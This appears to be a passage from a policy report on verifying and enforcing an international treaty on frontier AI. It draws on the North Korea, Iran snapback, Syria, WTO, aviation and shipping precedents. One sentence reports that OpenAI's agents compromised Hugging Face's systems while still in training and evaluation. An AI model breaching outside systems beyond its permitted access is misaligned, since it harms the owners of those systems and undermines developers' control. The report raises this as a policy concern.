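Secrecy is another obstacle. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for biological weapons partly to protect companies' proprietary information. AI inspections could expose far more. An inspector who copied the numbers that make up a trained model would have stolen the product itself, which can be worth billions of dollars.

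One solution is to run the inspectors' tests on the model inside sealed hardware that releases only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues think current versions of this technology are probably open to hacking, so companies and governments would have good reason to hesitate. An international agency might worry them less than inspectors from a rival state, who would have more to gain from stealing. But an agency would take longer to set up and would not have a major power's intelligence service.

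Finally, a model can have serious effects before it is released. A developer might use it privately to speed up research, and a government might use it for cyberattacks. Checks on public products would miss both uses. The September 2026 Call asks for testing before release, but even that might be too late, because OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems while the agents were still in training and evaluation. Inspectors would need access during development, when companies are most protective of their secrets.

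### How a compute threshold loses its force

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, and the fast end is about a 5.3-fold improvement a year.

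Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10²⁶ operations, and an agency sets its threshold there. If efficiency triples each year, the same capability will require 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, operations two years later. The table also shows how many H100s would have to run for three months to do the computation.

| Years later | Threefold a year | H100s | 5.3-fold a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
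| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6,100 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 6.8 × 10²³ | 220 |

The run would become too small for satellites to detect reliably after little more than a year at the slower of these two rates, and after about eight months at the faster. With a halving time of 14 months, the slow end of Ho's range, reaching the capability would still take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. Newer chips would further reduce the number of machines needed.

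The agency would have to halve the threshold every seven or eight months at the threefold rate, and every five months at the faster one, to keep it no more than twice as high as the capability requires. An annual conference would be too slow, so the treaty would have to let officials change the number without new ratification, much as the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold. The agency would also have to lower the size at which clusters must be registered, and find and inspect the extra sites.

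Constant monitoring could become very expensive. The earlier estimate was $1.25 million a year per site for inspectors, equipment and travel. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 sites would cost $12.5 billion a year. The real number of sites would be lower because many small data centres have no AI chips, but someone would have to identify them.

The agency also needs to know how far to lower the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest running a broad set of capability tests and lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. This would work for methods that developers reveal. But a company with a secret improvement would have good reason not to disclose it, so the agency might learn of it late.

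### Is imperfect detection good enough?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is worth having even if a cheat can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more costly. Evading one check can also expose the cheat to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that hides a data centre underwater. Satellites might miss it, but the state might have to hire one of the few companies with experience building underwater data centres, and an employee could reveal the project. If four independent checks each had a 30% chance of exposing a project, there would be a 76% chance that at least one succeeded.

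This argument is strongest for very large violations. By early 2025 companies were close to using hundreds of thousands of chips for frontier development, and a project of that size would be difficult to hide from satellites, suppliers and its own staff. A state that could hide only 10,000 chips would be far behind a rival working openly at that scale. Imperfect inspections could therefore reassure governments that nobody is secretly building far larger systems than everyone else.

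Inspectors could not guarantee a strict permanent cap on advanced AI. Ten thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about three days. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent a particular capability indefinitely, because chips and methods keep improving. They would use verification mainly to watch the most advanced systems, to give governments time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

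## What happens once a violation has been found?

Detection deters cheating only if a penalty is likely to follow, and inspectors do not impose penalties. Their findings pass through a series of decisions, most of which governments make. For nuclear safeguards there are five steps:

- Inspectors report the problem to the head of the IAEA, who passes the report to the board.
- The board decides whether the state has broken its obligations, and calls on it to put things right.
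- The board reports the breach to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
- The Security Council decides whether to order sanctions.
- Each UN member writes the sanctions into its own law and, as Wasil and colleagues point out, reports back to the UN on how it enforces them. A committee of Council members oversees this, often with a panel of expert investigators.

The IAEA can do little by itself except withdraw its help. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat note that the penalties in its Statute are limited to nuclear matters, such as suspending assistance or taking it back. That was a serious threat in 1957, when few countries could build a reactor alone. The threat meant much less to North Korea, which lost most of its technical aid in June 1994 and left the agency within days.

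Governments can also stop the process at any step. By November 2003 Iran had admitted 18 years of secret nuclear work, but the IAEA's board did not formally find it in breach until September 2005, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. In 2004 the board expressed serious concern about South Korea's secret enrichment but never reported it to the Security Council. The decision was defensible, since the amounts were tiny and South Korea was cooperating, but it showed that the board decides which breaches are serious enough to report.

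### North Korea

The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, but China opposed sanctions, and in May the Council only called on the country to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. It then negotiated a deal with the United States that froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors.

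That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT after all, and claimed it had to give only one more day's notice. The board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions for more than three years. It imposed them in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear device.

By the end of 2017, North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests, and the Council had unanimously adopted increasingly severe sanctions in response. The sanctions banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, and required other countries to send its workers home. According to South Korea's trade agency, North Korean exports fell by about 86% in 2018. North Korea still kept its weapons, and the research institute SIPRI estimated in 2025 that it had about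 50 warheads.

The Council's unity on North Korea ended in May 2022, when Russia and China vetoed further sanctions over its missile tests. On 28 March 2024 Russia ended the monitoring of the existing sanctions by vetoing the renewal of a panel of eight experts. Since 2009 the panel had investigated how states were applying the sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* explains. Its last report, also in March 2024, described 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks that had brought in about $3 billion over seven years. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained, according to the Associated Press (2024), which reported Western accusations that Russia was protecting its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the veto arguably the third step in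 a systematic Russian effort to undermine sanctions that Russia had once supported.

The sanctions themselves are still legally binding. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team in October 2024, and it can probably find much of what the panel found. But all eleven are opponents of North Korea or allies of its opponents, which makes it easier for Russia and China to dismiss the team's reports.

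### Iran

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. In July the Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and in December it imposed its first sanctions, more than four years after an opposition group exposed the plant at Natanz. It added further sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010. Iran ignored most of the Council's requirements, according to *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), a report by the US Congressional Research Service.

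The UN sanctions still slowed the nuclear programme and gave legal cover to much harsher American and European measures. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened to penalize foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and much more inspection, and the Council lifted its sanctions. It is hard to say how much of this the sanctions achieved. Iran negotiated seriously only after they began to hurt, but the United States had also dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment entirely.

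A penalty gives a state a reason to comply only if complying ends the penalty. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and brought back the sanctions it had promised to relieve, even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran began breaking those limits a year later. By 2025 its stock of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times what the deal allowed, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025).

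### How snapback got around the veto

The negotiators of the 2015 deal expected that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China might then veto new sanctions. They therefore arranged for the Security Council to vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to impose them again.

Normally, a government that wants the UN Security Council to impose sanctions needs nine votes and no veto. Under Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2015, any party to the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council that it believed Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the old sanctions off. If it did not, they returned automatically. Russia could not veto their return, because it required no resolution. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto a resolution to keep them off.

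The United States tried to use this "snapback" in August 2020. Other parties to the deal argued that it had lost the right by leaving in 2018, and the Secretary-General declined to act (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026). The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost nobody applied them.

Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. On 19 September a draft resolution to keep the sanctions off received only four votes, from Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council blocks bid to end Iran sanctions* (2025). A week later, a proposal by Russia and China to extend the deadline to April 2026 also received four votes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution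 Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September without anyone needing to use a veto.

Russia, China and Iran say this never legally happened. They argue that the three European governments had broken their own commitments under the deal, that they had skipped parts of its procedure for settling disputes, and that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. The Europeans reply that they began the dispute procedure in January 2020 and followed the resolution exactly. Their argument is probably stronger, because the resolution required only that a party believe Iran was in serious breach, and Iran plainly was. But no court has ruled on the question, and Russia and China can act on their own view.

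China and Russia have obstructed the bodies that oversee the UN sanctions on Iran. The sanctions committee had no chair in July 2026 because Council members could not agree on one, according to *Iran* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. In September China and Russia again rejected the committee's legitimacy, which in effect blocked its work (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Snapback had restored the sanctions automatically, but the committee's expert panel still needed an ordinary vote to continue. On 17 September the two countries vetoed its renewal, although 11 members voted for it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

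Meanwhile, the normal route of referral to the UN Security Council has produced nothing. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the Council until 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). When the Council met on 27 October, Russia and China opposed even the agenda, which passed because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. The head of the IAEA again asked Iran for access (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

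### Could an AI agreement copy snapback?

The device had three advantages in Iran's case that an AI agreement would lack. The Council already had sanctions it could bring back, so nobody had to negotiate them during a crisis. Iran wanted the sanctions lifted badly enough to accept that they could return. Iran was also not a permanent member, so Russia and China only had to give up their veto over punishing another country, which is much easier than giving up a veto over their own punishment.

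The Council could use the same method against a smaller state that broke an AI agreement, if all five permanent members had approved it beforehand. To use the method against the United States or China, the Council would need that country to vote for a resolution that let others impose sanctions on it later, which seems very unlikely.

An AI treaty could instead put the automatic penalty outside the Security Council. Belfield's plan, which would let only certified states import advanced chips, would suit this well. If certificates expired every year, a state would lose its supply unless the other members voted to renew its certificate. Al Ramiah and colleagues' chip licences could work the same way, and the hardware would then apply the penalty itself. Neither method would penalise the United States much while it controls most of the chip supply.

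To avoid repeating what went wrong with snapback, the drafters should also say whether a state that has left the agreement may still trigger the penalty, and whether a complainant must have kept its own commitments. They should use the same automatic rule to protect the investigators and their budget. A single government could trigger snapback by stating that it believed there had been a violation, so an AI treaty might also require a finding from the inspectors to make the penalty harder to misuse.

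### Syria

In September 2013 the Security Council unanimously ordered Syria to give up its chemical weapons and decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply. The Council would still have to vote on those measures, although the wording made them sound automatic.

In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to establish who was using chemical weapons in the Syrian war. By October 2016 the team had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed the sanctions that the Council had promised in 2013. Later that year the team found that Syria had also used sarin at Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the team's renewal three times in October and November, both before and after the team published that finding, and the team closed.

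The members of the OPCW, where no country has a veto, then bypassed the Council. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. In April 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any member.

The suspension came four years after the attacks and did Syria little harm. Still, the investigations produced an official record that Russia could not block, and prosecutors may be able to use it now that the government has fallen. An AI agency in which no state had a veto could likewise name a violator, publish the evidence and take away that state's vote, even if it were the United States or China.

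But investigators may find it harder to start a case against a major power. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil (2024) noted in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that no official OPCW investigation had followed.

### Force without the Council's permission

States have sometimes punished suspected violators themselves. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack but did not penalize Israel. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase, three days after the chemical attack at Khan Shaykhun. The strike evidently did not deter the Syrian government for long, because a year later the United States struck again, with Britain and France, after another chemical attack at Douma.

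The Israeli and American attacks on Iran, in June 2025 and again from February 2026, were much larger, and the Council authorised none of them. Both governments claimed self-defence, but Iran had not used a nuclear weapon or, so far as inspectors knew, built one. The Arms Control Association calls the 2025 strikes illegal. According to a report in Tabnak, the head of the IAEA told his board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the principles of the UN Charter. Vetoes have also blocked attempts in the Council to end the war that the February strikes started (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

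The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants did more physical damage to them than 20 years of resolutions, but inspectors lost access as a result. MIRI's draft treaty, which would permit strikes on data centres, could create the same problem. After a strike, the state would have a strong reason to hide its remaining chips and keep inspectors out. A strike on a small country's only large data centre might still set the country back by years, because it would struggle to replace the chips.

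The table compares how long each case took. It starts from the first formal finding, which often came years after the violation itself.

| Case | Formal finding | First UN sanctions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | April 1993 | October 2006 | 13 years 6 months |
| Iran, first referral | September 2005 | December 2006 | 1 year 3 months |
| Iran, through snapback | June 2025 | September 2025 | About 3½ months |
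| Syria, chemical attacks | August 2016 | Vetoed | Never |

Even the quickest of these took longer than the three-month training run described in the previous section.

### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known estimate of how often economic sanctions succeed, 34%, comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg, which covers cases since 1914. The book scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. It then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. A case can therefore count as a success even if the target gave way only partly, as long as sanctions contributed substantially. The success rate was about half for modest demands, such as releasing a prisoner, and about 30% for major changes of policy.

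Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in their 1990 edition and accepted only five, or about 4% of the 115 cases. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the other side's demands after sanctions were threatened or used, and if nothing else explained the concession better. He found that force had settled 18 of the other 35 cases. In eight the target had never conceded, six were trade disputes rather than attempts to change a government's policy, and three were too unclear to judge.

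Elliott replied that Pape had set too high a standard. Governments often use sanctions alongside threats of force, she argued, and it makes little sense to give the sanctions no credit. She has a point, since Pape was asking whether sanctions could replace war, which few governments expect of them. But his recount shows how much of the one-third figure depends on the researchers' judgment of what caused what.

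Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho led a project that, unlike the previous two counts, looked specifically at the UN. It examined 63 episodes of UN sanctions aimed at particular people, companies or goods between 1991 and 2013. They distinguished three aims, and called sanctions effective if the UN had largely achieved the aim and the sanctions had at least reinforced other measures.

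| Study | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and co-authors | At least partial success, with a substantial contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | A significant concession that nothing else explains better | About 4% |
| Biersteker and co-authors: coerce | Target changed its behaviour | About 10% |
| Biersteker and co-authors: constrain | Target found the banned activity harder to carry out | About 27% |
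| Biersteker and co-authors: signal | Target and others understood which rule it had broken | About 27% |

Constraining the violator is probably the most relevant aim of sanctions for AI. A country that loses its supply of advanced chips may not change its policy, but it will have fewer chips. Sanctions failed to make North Korea disarm, but without them it would presumably have had more money and built more weapons, faster.

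All these rates may understate the value of sanctions because of a selection effect that Daniel Drezner has described. If a threat of sanctions is credible and the cost is high, the target often gives in before the sanctions start, so governments mostly end up imposing sanctions on stubborn targets. The data also omit states that never break an agreement because they fear sanctions.

Past success rates may overstate how well sanctions could enforce an AI agreement, because the sanctioning side has usually had a much larger economy than its target. UN sanctions have never targeted the United States or China, the two countries that matter most here, so there is no success rate for either.

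### What trade law does differently

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best example of a body whose penalties have been used against major powers. If one member thinks another is breaking the rules, the two must first hold talks. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel of three or five experts to rule on it. A losing member then gets a reasonable time to change its law, usually no more than 15 months. If it doesn't, the complainant may ask to raise tariffs on its goods by an amount equal to the continuing harm. An arbitrator settles any disagreement about the amount. In 2019, for example, the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against $7.5 billion a year of European imports over subsidies to Airbus.

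As with snapback, a World Trade Organization ruling takes effect unless members vote to stop it. Every member must agree to reject the ruling, including the state that won. Before 1995, any member could block a ruling, including the state that lost. Permission to retaliate now works the same way as a ruling. Major powers sometimes accept enforcement against themselves. The United States and China both accepted this arrangement because each gained a great deal from other countries obeying the same rules.

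Researchers and WTO officials have usually estimated that members comply with 80% to 90% of rulings, though often late and sometimes grudgingly. Members seldom have to retaliate. In 2003, after the United States lost a case over its steel tariffs, the European Union threatened duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the 2004 presidential election. President Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks.

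Small countries have much less power to retaliate. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Because raising tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt its own people, they let it suspend American copyrights and patents instead. It never did, and the United States never fully complied. This suggests that under an AI agreement, the United States and China could penalize each other, but Kenya could do little to either.

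The United States later stopped the system from working. Members appoint the WTO's seven appeal judges by consensus, and since 2017 the United States has blocked every appointment, complaining that the judges had gone beyond their powers. Each appeal needs three judges, and in December 2019 the number fell to one. Since then, a losing state has been able to keep a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that cannot be heard. Indonesia did this in 2022 over its ban on nickel exports, and the United States did it in 2023 after losing another set of cases over steel.

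The European Union, China, Japan and several dozen other WTO members have agreed to use a substitute appeals process among themselves, but it doesn't bind the United States, which has not joined. The WTO rules protected rulings from obstruction but not the appointment of judges, much as the snapback rules protected the sanctions but not the expert panel.

### Do agreements need penalties at all?

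Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that penalties are the wrong remedy for most treaty violations. In their view, states mostly keep their agreements because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, then build policies and offices around them, and reconsidering each obligation every day would take too much effort. When states do fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill to comply, or changes take time. They also considered penalties expensive, hard to organise and rarely used. They preferred reporting, technical help and discussion, with pressure on a government to justify itself.

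Some violations can be resolved without sanctions, as the destruction of chemical weapons shows. The United States missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline by 11 years because the work was difficult and dangerous, and local communities objected to burning nerve agents nearby. Sanctions would not have solved these problems. The other members asked for regular progress reports and kept inspectors at the plants, and the United States eventually destroyed the rest of its stockpile.

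George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance is high but thought this was largely because most treaties require little of states, just as drivers would obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour without any police. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a deep agreement, each state gives up more, so it gains more by cheating while the others comply. The penalty for cheating has to grow with this gain, or states will either cheat or refuse to sign deep agreements.

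Their argument is difficult to test, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. An agreement that needs penalties also won't necessarily have them available. The sanctions studies support Chayes and Chayes's view that penalties are unreliable. The cases of North Korea and Syria support the view of Downs and his co-authors that a determined government breaks an agreement when it expects to escape penalties.

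Both descriptions could apply to AI, depending on the rule. A duty to report serious incidents is fairly shallow. Companies would often break it because they disagreed about what counts as serious, or because a small regulator could not keep up, and advice would help more than sanctions. A cap on training compute is about as deep as an agreement can be. It would require the United States and China to stop work that their companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on and that both governments consider vital to their security. If the cap were set above anything the companies planned to do, they would comply with it without changing their plans.

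### An illustrative calculation

The choice facing a government that is tempted to cheat can be written as a simple inequality. A breach is deterred when:

chance of detection × chance of a response × cost imposed > gain from cheating

The chance of a response is the chance that somebody imposes the penalty once inspectors have found the breach. The figures below are invented, except for the 76% chance of detection, which was calculated earlier for four independent checks that each have a 30% chance of exposing a project. Suppose a government expects to gain $50 billion from a forbidden training run, and full sanctions would cost it $200 billion.

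| Situation | Detection | Response | Cost imposed | Expected cost | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detection, reliable response | 76% | 90% | $200 billion | $137 billion | Yes |
| One check, reliable response | 30% | 90% | $200 billion | $54 billion | Barely |
| Good detection, likely veto | 76% | 5% | $200 billion | $7.6 billion | No |
| Certain detection, likely veto | 100% | 5% | $200 billion | $10 billion | No |
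| Good detection, a rival acts alone | 76% | 50% | $150 billion | $57 billion | Barely |

Deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response and the size of the penalty, so a very low chance of a response cancels almost all the deterrence that inspections provide. Even perfect inspection fails if a veto is likely. A single weak check is enough to deter the breach if a penalty reliably follows. With 76% detection, the chance of a response would have to be at least 33% to deter the breach. If that chance stayed at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $1.3 trillion.

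Inspections can still be worth having when the Security Council is blocked, as the last row shows. The inspectors' evidence might persuade a rival government to impose its own tariffs or cut off supplies, and this could be enough. But the rival's most natural response is to resume its own forbidden training. Fear of this response may be what holds an agreement between two major powers together. Carrying it out would take away much of the cheat's gain, but it would also end the agreement.

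The calculation assumes that governments weigh risks rationally and can put a dollar value on what they want, but real governments often get both wrong. Sanctions can also come too late. North Korea had already tested a bomb when the first sanctions arrived, and a trained model is similarly hard to take back. The largest difficulty is the size of the gain. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent lead over every rival might value it far above $50 billion, and perhaps above any loss that sanctions could impose. The only way to stop such a government would be to keep it from finishing the training run.

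## Can an agreement between governments bind private AI companies?

Private companies do most frontier AI training, so a government trying to stop a forbidden training run would usually have to stop a company. Companies cannot join a treaty, but governments have imposed international rules on chemical makers, airlines, shipowners and banks, often with better results than the record of UN sanctions would suggest.

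### How few companies there are

Belfield thinks international rules on frontier AI could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The first four are based in California. The best-known Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Few other developers are near their level, though France has Mistral AI.

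These companies are rich and growing fast. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and a Reuters report in August put Anthropic's above $65 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so the figures are uncertain. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would take in about as much in half a day as the OPCW spends in a year. Google and Meta account for a large part of the $725 billion that four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

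Ten AI companies would be easier to regulate than the roughly 5,000 chemical plants the OPCW can inspect. But each company has far more money for lawyers and lobbyists than a typical chemical plant, and its home government has more reason to protect it.

### From a treaty to a company

An obligation in a treaty usually reaches a company in four steps:

- The state ratifies the treaty.
- Its legislature passes a law that turns the state's obligation into a duty on companies, with penalties.
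- A regulator gets the staff and legal powers to check that companies comply.
- If a company refuses, the regulator goes to court or uses its own power to fine the company or close a site.

In some countries, such as the Netherlands, courts can apply certain treaty provisions directly. In the United States, many treaties have no effect in court until Congress passes a law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom police had not told of their right to consular help. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President Bush told state courts to comply, but in 2008 the US Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's order bound Texas, because Congress had passed no law to carry out the obligation. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of its obligation.

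The second step can also take years. Congress did not pass the law that the Chemical Weapons Convention required until October 1998, 18 months after the treaty took effect, and inspections of American commercial plants began in 2000. Other countries, which had been opening their plants to inspectors for three years by then, complained about the delay. By the early 2020s, only about 120 of the convention's 193 members had laws covering all its basic requirements. Many of the others have little chemical industry, so the gaps in their laws matter less.

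For an AI treaty, this step would matter most in the United States and China, because nearly all frontier developers are based there. A similar delay in those two countries would leave these developers free to carry on.

### Inspecting chemical plants without taking their secrets

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can be turned into mustard gas. Under the convention, companies that make or use such chemicals above certain quantities report them to their own government, which passes the information to the OPCW. The OPCW then chooses plants to visit, and government officials escort its inspectors. A visit to a plant that makes a common industrial chemical lasts at most 24 hours. The inspectors check that the plant matches what the company reported and is not making any of the most dangerous chemicals.

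Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 of these inspections a year. That is about one visit per plant every 20 years, although inspectors visit riskier plants more often. The OPCW has carried out more than 4,000 of them, and most of the problems it has reported were mistakes in declarations. This record suggests that outsiders can inspect thousands of private sites without ruining the companies that own them. It is only weak evidence that the industry is free of serious violations, since a 24-hour visit every couple of decades could easily miss them.

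Companies worried mainly about trade secrets. The convention has an annex on confidentiality, and inspectors sign secrecy agreements that continue after they leave the job. A plant can cover unrelated equipment, as in a challenge inspection. Inspectors can also run their chemical analyser in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a list of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. The United States went further than the convention's drafters wanted. Its law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that no sample leave the country for testing.

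The system worked because the industry accepted it. American chemical makers advised the negotiators, took part in trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify. They stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out, and they did not want to be associated with poison gas.

Sealed hardware that reports only "pass" or "fail" might check AI models in roughly the way the blinded analyser checks chemicals. But a chemical inspector can confirm that certain substances are absent without examining the manufacturing process, whereas an AI inspector would often need to examine the training data and code, which the developer most wants to hide.

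### Airlines and the governments that oversee them

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for airlines but does not inspect them. Since 1999 it has audited governments, checking whether each has the laws, inspectors and licensing system to oversee its own airlines. ICAO has no power to ground an aircraft, but it publishes a score for each country and warns the other members if it finds a serious danger.

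Other governments do have that power within their own airspace. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has judged whether foreign governments meet ICAO's standards. If one fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The European Union bans individual airlines, and sometimes every airline from a country.

In 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand, where tourism is a large part of the economy, rewrote its aviation law, created a new regulator and recertified its international airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, 28 months after publishing it, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025. India, which the FAA downgraded in January 2014, got its rating back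 in about 14 months.

The penalty falls on airlines for their government's failure, which seems unfair, but it gives them a strong reason to demand better regulation. It works because an airline cannot replace Tokyo or New York with another destination. Trager and colleagues' plan to certify states on AI has a similar structure.

Foreign regulators have also restricted a powerful American company's access to their markets. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft as safe, was still defending it then and did not ground it until 13 March. Foreign regulators had no authority of their own to inspect Boeing's factories, but they could ban its aircraft from their airspace. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with the 737 MAX until January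 2023.

### Ships that register wherever they like

A ship must follow the safety and pollution rules of the country whose flag it flies, and an owner can choose almost any flag. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two fifths of the world's shipping capacity, most of it for foreign owners. A country that earns fees from registration has a reason to be lenient, so critics call such countries' flags "flags of convenience".

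In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Their agreement, the Paris Memorandum, is not itself a treaty but relies on the conventions of the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Those conventions require port states to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships from countries that haven't joined them, so an owner can't avoid the rules in these ports by registering a ship in such a country. Inspectors can hold an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it. They inspect ships more often if the flag country has a bad record, and they can ban a ship from the region's ports after repeated detentions.

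About 11% of inspections under the Paris Memorandum ended in a detention in 1995, compared with around 4% in recent years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because inspectors have changed how they choose ships. But flag states have also improved, and Liberia now advertises its good inspection record to attract shipowners.

This works only for ships that need those ports. Hundreds of old tankers now carry Russian oil to buyers in Asia, often under obscure or false flags, and stay out of European harbours.

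An AI developer could similarly move its headquarters or its largest data centres to a lenient country. The countries where its customers live could copy the port states and demand the same tests of every model sold there, wherever the company trained it. But unlike port inspectors, who can walk through a ship's engine room, their regulators could examine only the product, because the data centres where it was trained would remain abroad.

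### Lists that work through banks

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty. The G7, a group of rich democracies, created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes recommendations, sends assessors to see whether countries follow them, and puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". It puts the worst cases, currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, on a black list.

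FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks put pressure on the countries it lists by checking payments from them more closely or by no longer dealing with their banks. Banks do this because their own regulators can punish them severely. HSBC, for example, paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over money laundering and sanctions violations.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. By the end of 2024, FATF had named more than 100 countries and territories, and more than 80 had made the reforms it asked for and left the list. Some of those reforms changed the law more than its enforcement, because passing a law is easier than convicting money launderers.

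FATF's lists work because so much international business passes through banks that need access to dollars. FATF has never listed the United States, which issues those dollars. The country stayed off the grey list even after FATF's assessors gave it the lowest possible grade in 2016 for letting people hide who owns a company.

### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty that made private companies stop producing something profitable. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments gave their producers shrinking quotas, which the United States wrote into its Clean Air Act. They also added three measures that made the quotas easier to accept.

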